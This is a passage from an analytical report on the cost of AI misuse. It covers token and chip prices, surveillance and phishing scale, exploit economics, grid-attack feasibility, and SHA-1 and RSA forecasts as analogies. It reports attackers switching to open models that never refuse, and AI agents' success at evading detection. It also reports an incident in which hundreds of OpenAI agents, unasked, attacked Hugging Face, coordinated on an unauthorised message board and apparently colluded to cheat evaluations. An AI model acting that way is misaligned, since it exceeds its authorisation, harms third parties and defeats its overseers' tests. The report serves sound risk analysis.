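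Buying can be cheaper than renting for someone who uses the chips all the time. Yuan and Long assume that a machine with eight H100s costs $350,000, lasts two years and draws 5 kilowatts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to $2.62 per chip per hour, slightly less than the rent. If the machine lasted four years, the cost would fall to $1.37. But an owner who used it only a tenth of the time over two years would pay about $25 per chip for each hour of use. Buying therefore suits a government that monitors cameras day and night, but not a criminal who needs a week of computing.

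Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, so an estimate based on rents would have risen over the year while one based on list prices would have fallen. Phillips argues that AI companies already spend more on providing their models than they can charge. If so, today's list prices understate the cost for people who run models themselves, and those prices could rise again.

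### What lower precision costs in quality

Lowering the precision rounds the model's parameters, which changes its output slightly and sometimes makes it worse. The loss of quality is usually small at 8 bits but often larger at 4 bits, where it varies between models and tasks.

Whether lower precision saves money overall depends on the cost of a failed attempt. If tokens are the only expense, going from 8 to 4 bits halves the cost per attempt, so it saves money unless the success rate also falls by half. If people must review the output, a much smaller drop can cancel the saving. In Musser's model, reviewing a draft costs about 9 cents. If lower precision reduced the usable share of drafts from 75% to 70%, reviewing enough drafts for 10 million posts would cost about $84,000 more, which is over 500 times the $160 that the tokens would cost at list price.

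Savings from lower precision are also limited. Going from 16 to 4 bits cuts the memory traffic for the weights fourfold, but a developer can do that only once. The investment firm a16z expected the cost of running models to keep falling but was less sure about further gains from lower precision.

### How many chips the cameras would need

In Patel's scenario, AI processes one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras, at 1,000 tokens per frame. That is 10 billion tokens a second, or 864 trillion a day. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that all AI use in China came to more than 140 trillion tokens a day, so the cameras would need about six times that.

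The 96-accelerator system that runs DeepSeek-R1 generates 2,787 tokens a second per chip, so generating 10 billion tokens a second would take 3.6 million chips. But the model would mostly be reading tokens from the cameras, which is faster than generating them. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The table shows how many H100s models of different sizes would need, assuming each chip reaches 40% of that speed and does two operations per parameter for each token. The costs use Yuan and Long's figures for buying and running H100s.

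| Basis | Tokens per second per chip | Chips needed | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured writing speed of DeepSeek-R1 | 2,787 | 3.6 million | $157 billion | $82 billion |
| Reading with 37 billion active parameters | 5,300 | 1.9 million | $82 billion | $43 billion |
| Reading with 4 billion parameters | 49,000 | 200,000 | $8.8 billion | $4.6 billion |

The last two rows leave out the separate network that turns a picture into tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that network can need at least as much computing as the language model. That would at least double the last row, to $9 billion a year or more, which is reasonably close to the $12.6 billion calculated earlier from the list price of Gemma 3 4B. If the model also wrote 100 tokens about each frame, it would need another 360,000 chips at DeepSeek-R1's measured speed.

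Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of $800 billion for investment by the largest American cloud companies in 2026. Buying enough chips for the first row would cost a fifth of that, and buying enough for the last row would cost about 1%. The larger system would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Multiplying a list price by a number of tokens assumes that the buyer can get any quantity at that price. This is reasonable for a phishing campaign but doubtful for an agency that wants millions of accelerators, because an order of that size would raise prices and might take years to fill. The camera scenario is feasible for the US government on existing hardware if the model is small, but the supply of accelerators could limit its use of a large model even if the money were available.

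*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) reports similar limits on a much smaller scale in network security, where language models read the raw security logs of a test network. The best model was 3.7 times too slow to keep up and would have cost $37 million a year, and only 3.8% of what it flagged was correct. Using ordinary software to condense the logs into signs of an attack before the model read them cut the cost 18,000-fold, to about $2,000 a year. Cameras may not allow such a large saving, but the result suggests that filtering could matter more than token prices.

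### RAND's simulated campaigns

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) also started from hardware, but for much smaller tasks. He estimated the computing needed for four kinds of misuse: phishing inside a company, a network of fake social media accounts, phone scams with cloned voices, and fake nude images. He based the size of most of these tasks on real events and considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

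Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic several small models needed at 16-bit precision on an NVIDIA V100, a chip from 2017. He then ran repeated random trials that varied the size of each campaign, the time available and the size of the model. He raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks he had left out, such as researching victims. Even with that increase, ten V100s were enough for every campaign, and he put their price on eBay at only thousands of dollars.

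The formula for writing speed gives a similar result. Puri's largest phishing campaign requires writing 25,000 messages of 500 tokens in 15 days, or about ten tokens a second. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so writing one token at a time at that speed requires reading about 580 gigabytes a second from memory. The tenfold allowance raises this to 5.8 terabytes a second. A V100 reads about 0.9 terabytes a second, so six or seven of them would be enough.

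Most of Puri's assumptions make the campaigns look harder than they are. An attacker could cut the traffic for the weights 256-fold by running the model at 4 bits and writing 64 messages at once. But one assumption makes the campaigns look easier, because Puri compared them with a V100's speed and ignored its memory capacity. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, so the largest model would not fit on one chip at 16 bits, though it would at 4 bits.

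The phishing campaign's 12.5 million tokens would cost $5 at a provider charging $0.40 per million. Puri's conclusion that such campaigns need little hardware therefore holds, and limiting access to powerful chips would not stop them.

It is less certain that small models are good enough, and Puri acknowledges that this is not fully proven. His evidence on phishing comes from the study by Heiding and colleagues, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model. He extends the result to small models because several of them have since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes for the better of two answers. Those votes do not test whether an email would fool the person reading it.

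Puri also found, based on more than 5,000 open-weight models, that the model size needed for a given score on a set of standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He warned that developers may have tuned some of the models to do well on the tests.

Puri's figures are also inconsistent with his claim that five ordinary uses of AI each need more computing than any of the campaigns. He argues from this claim that rules strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop normal business. His table gives 10 to 100 trillion operations for a day of transcribing calls at a call centre, but even his smallest campaign of fake social media posts, with 2.5 million tokens from a model with 2 billion parameters, takes about 10,000 trillion. The argument holds for the larger uses, such as training a system that recommends products.

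### How the starting price changes the trend

To show that commercial models were becoming cheaper too, Puri compared GPT-4 in early 2023, at $120 per million output tokens, with GPT-4.1, which costs about 15 times less. The $120 was the price of the GPT-4 version that accepted 32,000 tokens at once. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists the standard version at $60, so the price fell 7.5-fold for anyone writing emails or short posts. The $120 price is a fair starting point only for tasks with long inputs, which GPT-4.1 also accepts.

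A 15-fold fall over the 25 months between the two models is about 3.7-fold a year, and a 7.5-fold fall is about 2.6-fold a year. The choice of the later model affects the annual rate even more. In Epoch AI's price data, which combine input and output prices, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge and cost $0.18 per million tokens. That is a 208-fold fall in under two years, or about 17-fold a year.

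### Measured rates of decline

Epoch AI used data from April 2023 to March 2025 to find the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on each of six tests. The price of matching a score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Part of the range comes from how the rate is calculated. Epoch AI reported that the price of matching GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The actual price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's rate is higher because it comes from a trend line that starts above the first price and ends below the last.

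In a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI later described these data as less than ideal evidence, because they don't account for models that reason at length and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests or trained them on the questions. The article suggests a rate of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year instead, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

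Gundlach and colleagues measured that range only for models that offered the best value when they were released. Across all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. An attacker gets the faster rate by always switching to the best-value model, but may see no fall at all if they keep using a familiar one.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 1.3-fold fall in price a year to cheaper hardware and about a 3-fold fall to better models and software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more exact figure for models and software on the science questions, which is 3.22-fold with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Hardware and software together give about 4.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the remaining fall to competition, which can lower prices only until providers have no profit left.

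Average prices fell quickly in 2026. Phillips reports that one index of what customers pay dropped 54% from its peak in late May, to less than $1 per million tokens in October. Another index, which covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its peak in late February. At those rates, the indexes would fall about 7-fold and 2.7-fold in a year. But measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend, and neither index tracks the price of a fixed task. The averages fell partly because customers moved to cheaper models and AI agents reuse stored input, which providers sell at a discount.

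### More tokens per task

If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses five times as many, a task costs only half as much as before.

Newer models can need fewer tokens for the same task. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to about fivefold over a full year.

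People use more tokens when they give new models harder work. The cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the first section noted. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a test of abstract puzzles. They also found that roughly half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares scores with the number of tokens used and finds diminishing returns, with performance eventually levelling off. Newer models tend to score higher and can make use of more tokens. An attacker who spends more on running an old model may therefore gain little, while one who pays for a newer model may succeed at something that was previously impossible.

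According to Phillips, businesses' use of tokens kept growing in August and September 2026 while their spending stayed flat. Misuse could follow the same pattern, with attackers using cheaper tokens to make more attempts or try harder targets instead of saving money. Last year's estimate of the cost of a given attack would then be too high, but an estimate of attackers' total spending could still be right.

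### Is it ten times cheaper every year?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel wrote that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year. That is within the range of measured rates for some tasks, but the rate varies by task. The table applies four rates to his $31.5 billion camera estimate.

| Yearly fall in price | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
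| 10-fold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5-fold (lower end of the main estimates) | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 4.2-fold (hardware and software only) | $7.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $101 million |
| 1.7-fold (lowest scores on the science questions) | $18.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |

The slow rate in the last row may be the most relevant to cameras. Small, cheap models can already describe a street scene, so the task resembles the easier ones in Gundlach and colleagues' data. But they tested science, mathematics and programming, and their results may not apply to pictures.

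A tenfold annual fall in price becomes harder to sustain over a longer forecast. Four years of it would cut the price 10,000-fold. If hardware keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, it would contribute a factor of about 3, and other changes would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3,500. If that came only from shrinking the model, a model with 4 billion parameters would have to shrink to about a million. A network that small can detect a person in a picture but cannot describe in words what the person is doing. Using fewer tokens per frame, or skipping frames in which nothing changes, would provide some of the saving but would lose detail or change the task.

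Epoch AI also expects models below some minimum size to lack strong general abilities, and notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable outside the tests. A slower fall would hardly matter for phishing, but for the cameras, assuming a tenfold rather than a 1.7-fold fall changes the 2028 estimate by a factor of 35.

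## Costs that token prices leave out

An estimate of what an attack costs can be far off even when it uses the right token price. It may count only the attempts that worked, leave out the people who check results and run the operation, or compare AI with an expert the attacker would never have hired. It may also assume that defenders, AI companies and other attackers won't change what they do. Most of these errors make misuse look cheaper than it is, but some make it look more expensive.

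### Failed attempts

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends reporting the expected cost per success, failed runs included, alongside the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
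|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting badly used cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a one-day vulnerability | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. An estimate based only on successful runs would be 78 times too low for the first task and 135 times too low for the second. Looking only at the 1.7% success rate causes the opposite error of underestimating the threat, because many criminals can afford $224.

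Attackers also pay to search targets that have no flaw. Anthropic had AI agents examine 2,849 new smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5 did this for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total. Each flaw cost an average of $1,738 to find, and the total profit was $218 before labor costs.

A model with expensive tokens can cost less per success if it needs fewer steps and fails less often. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models 39 hacking puzzles, three times each, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solved puzzle. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% at a higher cost of $1.45, partly because it used its tools seven times as often. Under an 80-cent limit, DeepSeek's cost would have fallen to $1.03, but it would have solved only 76.1%. All these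 costs per solved puzzle are probably three times too high, because the paper, *Beyond Success Rate*, seems to divide the bill for three rounds by the successes in an average round. The error doesn't affect the ranking.

Cheap models sometimes produce more exploits per dollar than expensive ones. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports results on ExploitGym, the test of known vulnerabilities on which Mythos Preview did well. It gives 8.64 exploits per $1,000 ($116 each) for a system of parallel agents using the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and 4.19 ($239 each) for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 had the benefit of the researchers' new system, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

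### When cost per success misleads

In Kassianik and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol cost the least per solved puzzle, 42 cents, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and refusals cost almost nothing. An attacker can't buy more successes at that price if the model refuses the same requests every time.

Failures can also alert the defender. Suppose that each failed attempt at Irregular's first task has a 10% chance of making the defender close the way in. The attacker then gets about nine attempts on average, spends $33 and succeeds only 15% of the time:

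0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.983 × 0.1) = 0.147

Across many similar targets, the cost per success is still $224. But an attacker can't raise the chance of success against a particular target above 15% by spending more, and an attacker who gets only one try has a 1.7% chance.

In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), agents reached their goal in 68.4% of 771 test runs, but a panel of AI judges found that they did so without leaving needless traces or causing damage in only 43.8% of all runs. Counting only those successes raises the cost per success by 56%.

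When a model never succeeds in a test, the test may have had too few runs. If 100 runs at $3.81 each all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which would put the cost per success at about $130. Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### From a bug to a usable attack

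When a model reports a flaw, somebody has to find out whether it is real. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, study "bugonomics", the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws. They distinguish a candidate report (a suspicion), an accepted vulnerability (one that the software's maintainers have confirmed), an exploitable vulnerability (one with a credible way to attack it) and an exploit chain (a combination of flaws and techniques that gives an attacker access under real conditions). In their model,

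cost per exploitable vulnerability = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them + cost of proving their impact) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine × share of those that are exploitable)

After Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for security flaws, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed it was $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. If an expert earning $100 to $250 an hour needed half an hour to two hours to check each report, checking would add $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. With both search and checking at their highest estimates, a tenfold fall in token prices would lower the combined cost by only 24%.

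Turning flaws into exploits cost more than finding them. Several hundred attempts on Firefox cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. They worked only in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for ways to break into Google's Chrome browser. Buyers pay that much for exclusive, reliable access that is hard to detect. That price reflects scarcity as well as work, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to turn a $2,000 exploit into a usable one.

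Leaving out these steps makes attacks look cheaper, but including all of a defender's checking costs can make them look too expensive. An attacker can often test an exploit automatically, since it either gives access or doesn't, and usually has no reason to care which flaw the exploit used. In the ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 broke in another 40 times through a flaw other than the intended one. Counting those cases would lower its cost per exploit from $116 to about $92.

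### Running a large operation

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. GovAI estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

The damage from a blackout of a given size is uncertain. GovAI's figures work out to about $143 per person per day. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes an earlier scenario by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power and the damage ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The totals depend on how long the power stays off and which losses are included.

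GovAI considered two routes to a $100 billion attack. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a blackout that cascades through the grid, and then keep power from being restored. GovAI found no single technical step that holds attackers back on either route. The main limit appears to be the operational capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

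Solving each technical step isn't enough for a plan to succeed. If a plan needs 50 break-ins to work at the same time and each independently has a 90% chance, all 50 succeed only about 0.5% of the time. Attackers can prepare spare targets, but this takes more people and time and gives defenders more chances to notice.

Risk models of smaller attacks also assume that large organisations carry them out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a criminal group with about ten members and $1 million, but names the world's leading cyber-capable institutions as the attackers in a blackout affecting about a million customers. For such an institution, the token price of an exploit is a negligible part of the attack's cost, so an estimate based on token prices would make the attack look far cheaper than it is.

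GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards specific to grid attacks. AI that let less skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. Leading states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, which is consistent with either deterrence or a lack of capability. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and a potentially more useful threshold.

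### Comparing AI with the wrong alternative

Many estimates compare the cost of using AI with an expert's wage. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the finding that GPT-4 can exploit one-day vulnerabilities for a few dollars each, and contrasts this with the cost of employing human attackers. But attackers often don't need to employ anyone to write an exploit. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) notes that malware and ready-made tools are freely available. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of more than 14,000 exploits for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. They also cite Verizon data in which attackers first got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through stolen or misused login details in 22%.

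AI saves an attacker the cost of the cheapest other way to reach the goal, minus the cost of using AI. If a free exploit already works, AI saves nothing, however much an expert would have charged. DCWeekly's operators were in a similar position, since they had copied articles before they used a language model.

Without AI, some attacks would not happen at all. If an expert earning $50 an hour took 20 minutes to check each of the 2,849 smart contracts in Anthropic's study, the search would take about 950 hours and cost $47,500. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, about $44,000 less. But nobody would pay $47,500 to steal $3,694, so the attacker's actual gain was $218. Using the expert's wage overstates the money that AI saves and hides the more important change, which is that AI made two thefts worth attempting.

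### How others respond

Cost estimates usually treat the target's defences as fixed, but defenders use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, many of which Mythos Preview had found. According to S&P Global, a US executive order in June 2026 set up a central channel for critical infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to cooperate on fixing vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

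Security fixes make an old cost estimate too low for the same target only once users have installed them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model noticed a fix that programmers had added to a project's public code 55 minutes before the test began. It had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared. Users received the fix four days later.

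AI companies can also withdraw access. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts in Kassianik and colleagues' test. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other changes may have contributed. An estimate that ignores refusals understates what misuse costs an unverified user. The capabilities of open-weight models limit this error, because DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused. An attacker who had to switch to it from GPT-5.5 would pay 25% more per success on these puzzles.

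Chinese state-sponsored hackers seem to have made a similar choice. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly use DeepSeek because it is cheap and less likely to refuse, according to *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, a 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Groups using AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the newsletter.

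Lower costs can also bring in new attackers and new targets. The newsletter describes an analysis of American water utilities by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Each utility serves a small area, so breaking into one by hand is rarely worth the effort, but AI could make it practical to attack many at once. In July 2026, cyberattacks hit more than 100 US water facilities. The next month, the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against the kind of control equipment these facilities use. These events fit the analysis but don't show how many of the July attacks depended on AI. If the analysis is right, an estimate that assumes a fixed number of attackers and targets understates total harm even if its cost per attack is correct.

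### Whether agents can take over these steps

If agents can check results and coordinate attacks themselves, the labour costs of those tasks become token costs and fall with token prices. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Later that year, agents showed some of the abilities they had lacked.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI had been running them on hacking tests and had not asked them to attack anyone. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The Center for AI Safety reports that the attack had eight workstreams and one agent assigned tasks to others to avoid duplicated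 work. GovAI identifies this kind of coordination as the main limit on a grid attack, although these agents had a single target.

The independent investigators of the incident also used AI agents, and spent about $400,000 on tokens. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators acknowledged their agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". This suggests that people still have to check the work agents do in such investigations.

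In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did better on single steps than on whole operations. It succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 56% of attempts to avoid detection. It completed seven of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. It solved 19 of 197 challenges against current products with their normal defences. Irregular concluded that the model was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

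A 28% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try one small water utility after another, but it is far too low for a plan that needs dozens of break-ins to work at the same time.

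## How risk analyses can allow for these errors

Cryptographers began forecasting the cost of attacks long before AI researchers did, and later attacks have tested some of their forecasts. One of the best-documented forecasts concerns SHA-1, a function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint instead of the file, so anyone who finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can obtain a signature on one and attach it to the other.

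### Forecasting the end of SHA-1

In October 2012 the security writer Schneier published Jesse Walker's projection of the cost of a SHA-1 collision in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker, of Intel, took an attack that needed 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 operations and assumed 2¹⁴ processor cycles for each, or 2⁷⁴ cycles in total. A server supplied 2⁶¹ cycles a year, so the attack would take 2¹³ (8,192) server-years. At Amazon's rental price of about 4 cents an hour, that came to $2.77 million. Assuming that servers would double in speed every 18 months while rents stayed the same, Walker projected a cost of about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He expected organised criminals to be able to afford a collision by 2018, and a university project to be able to afford one by 2021.

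Three years later, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, found a collision for SHA-1's internal building block, the compression function, in 10 days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). The attack let them choose a starting value that SHA-1 keeps fixed, so this was not yet a collision for SHA-1 itself. They projected that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, based on the speed of that run and Amazon's spot prices, the lower rates for spare machines.

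The first full SHA-1 collision came in February 2017. In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues put the cost of the more expensive of its two phases at $560,000 at list price or $110,000 at spot prices. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* presented a better method that cut the work about 11-fold, and calculated that a collision would cost $11,000 on gaming cards that rent for $35 a month.

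The table compares these costs with Walker's projection for the same year. The values for 2017 and 2020 follow from his 18-month doubling.

| Year and basis | Cost of a collision | Walker's projection | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, projected at spot prices | $75,000–120,000 | $700,000 | 5.8–9.3 |
| 2017, second phase at spot prices | $110,000 | $275,000 | 2.5 |
| 2017, second phase at list price | $560,000 | $275,000 | 0.5 |
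| 2020, better method on gaming cards | $11,000 | $69,000 | 6.2 |

The 2012 estimate, which Schneier (2017) called "pretty accurate" in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, was accurate partly because large errors cancelled out. Walker assumed that each SHA-1 operation took 2¹⁴ cycles on an ordinary processor, about 74 times the roughly 220 cycles implied by speeds that Stevens and colleagues measured in 2017. But the 2017 attack took the equivalent of almost nine times as many operations as he assumed, and a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the machine Amazon rented for 4 cents was about a tenth as powerful as Walker's server. Together, these two errors would have made the estimate about 86 times too low, roughly offsetting the first.

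Walker named the main things his projection left out, including GPUs and better attack methods, and warned that they made replacing SHA-1 more urgent. By 2020 both were in use, and his figure was six times too high.

### How much error a margin absorbs

Websites prove their identity with signed certificates, many of which relied on SHA-1. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates by 2017. According to Stevens and colleagues, this timetable was based on Walker's projection and left a one-year margin before criminals were expected to be able to afford an attack.

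A margin in years absorbs an error in cost according to a simple formula:

years of margin needed = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Walker's doubling every 18 months makes an attack 1.59 times cheaper each year, so a one-year safety margin covers a cost estimate that is 1.59 times too high. The 2015 re-estimate showed that his projection was 5.8 to 9.3 times too high, which would have required a margin of about four to five years. Criminals could in principle already afford a collision, and SHA-1 still accounted for 28% of certificate signatures that September. An industry body was about to vote on whether to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016. Stevens and colleagues recommended against doing so, and the proposal was withdrawn.

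Browsers escaped serious harm partly because the first attack was weak. An ordinary collision gives the attacker little control over what the two files contain. Forging an identity usually takes a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two files can begin differently. Leurent and Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 about three years after the browsers' deadline. They estimated its cost at $45,000 but paid $75,000, because GPU prices were higher than they had assumed and they lost time preparing. They used it to make two encryption keys with different owners' names and the same fingerprint, so that a signature on one was also valid for the other. An older version of the encryption program GnuPG still used SHA-1 by default for such signatures, years after browsers had dropped it.

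The formula gives different results for AI because prices have fallen much faster. The table uses the rates of decline measured for AI models, along with Walker's.

| Yearly fall in cost | How much sooner an attack becomes affordable if the estimate is 10 times too high | Time until an accurate estimate is 3 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.59-fold (Walker) | 5.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.7-fold (slowest AI rate) | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
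| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 6 months |

If the price of an AI task falls tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated starting cost changes the date when the task reaches a given price by only a year. The rate of decline then deserves more scrutiny than the starting cost. The starting cost matters much more if the task resembles those whose prices fall slowly.

### RSA and margins built into key size

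RSA, another widely used method for encryption and signatures, is secure as long as nobody can factor a large number into its two secret primes. The record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents.

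*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in Weis's case, Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The agents did not discover a new way to factor, but AI reduced the labour of programming the attack, which a forecast based only on the price of computing would have missed.

For a number N, the work needed by the best known method grows roughly as

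exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, which implies about 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs would need about a month. Renting them at the October 2026 customer price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 would cost about $22 million. This figure is rough because the formula ignores the heavy memory demands of the final stage and Weis's GPUs may not have been H100s. It also became outdated in November, when Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

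Organisations should treat 1024-bit keys as breakable by governments and large technology companies, though the cost is still too high for most criminals. According to McPherrin's *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (2026), the web is largely protected because it abandoned keys of this size more than a decade ago and now uses at least 2048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Even if that estimate were a million times too high, the number would still be 35,000 times as hard to factor.

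This margin holds only if attackers have no fundamentally better method. A large quantum computer would provide one, so the US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035.

Doubling the length of an encryption key requires little extra computation from its owner and makes the key billions of times harder to factor. Few defences against AI misuse can be strengthened in this way. No setting, for example, makes a phishing email billions of times harder to write. Analysts of AI misuse therefore mostly have to rely on leaving a margin of time and revising their estimates.

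### Ranges and sensitivity

The simplest improvement is to replace each single-number input with a range. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval. They fit a probability distribution to each answer and run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values from the distributions thousands of times and combine them. The output is a range of results with their probabilities.

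The size of the combined error depends on how the individual errors are related. As the first section explained, four threefold errors typically combine into a ninefold error if they are independent and an 81-fold error if they all go the same way. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the combined error is typically 32-fold. Correlated errors are likely when the same analyst chose all the inputs or when one cause, such as a better model, affects several inputs at once.

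Sensitivity analysis shows which input deserves more research. Musser's analysis of propaganda, for example, found that the speed of human reviewers mattered far more than the cost of running the model. Analysts usually vary one input at a time, so they can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Sensitivity analysis also can't test an input that the estimate leaves out. Varying server prices in Walker's calculation would not have revealed that attackers would use graphics cards.

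### Different bounds for attackers and defenders

An attacker and a defender need different figures from the same analysis. In the 2017 collision, for example, Stevens and colleagues were lucky. They had expected to need about 2.5 times as many partial solutions as they actually needed, so the expected cost of the second phase at spot prices was about $275,000, not $110,000.

If each partial solution has the same small chance of leading to a collision, the chance of success after spending x times the expected cost is 1 − e^(−x). Stevens and colleagues had about a one in three chance of finishing as cheaply as they did. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of success would need about $820,000. But spending only $14,000 would give an attacker a 5% chance, which a defender protecting something valuable can't ignore.

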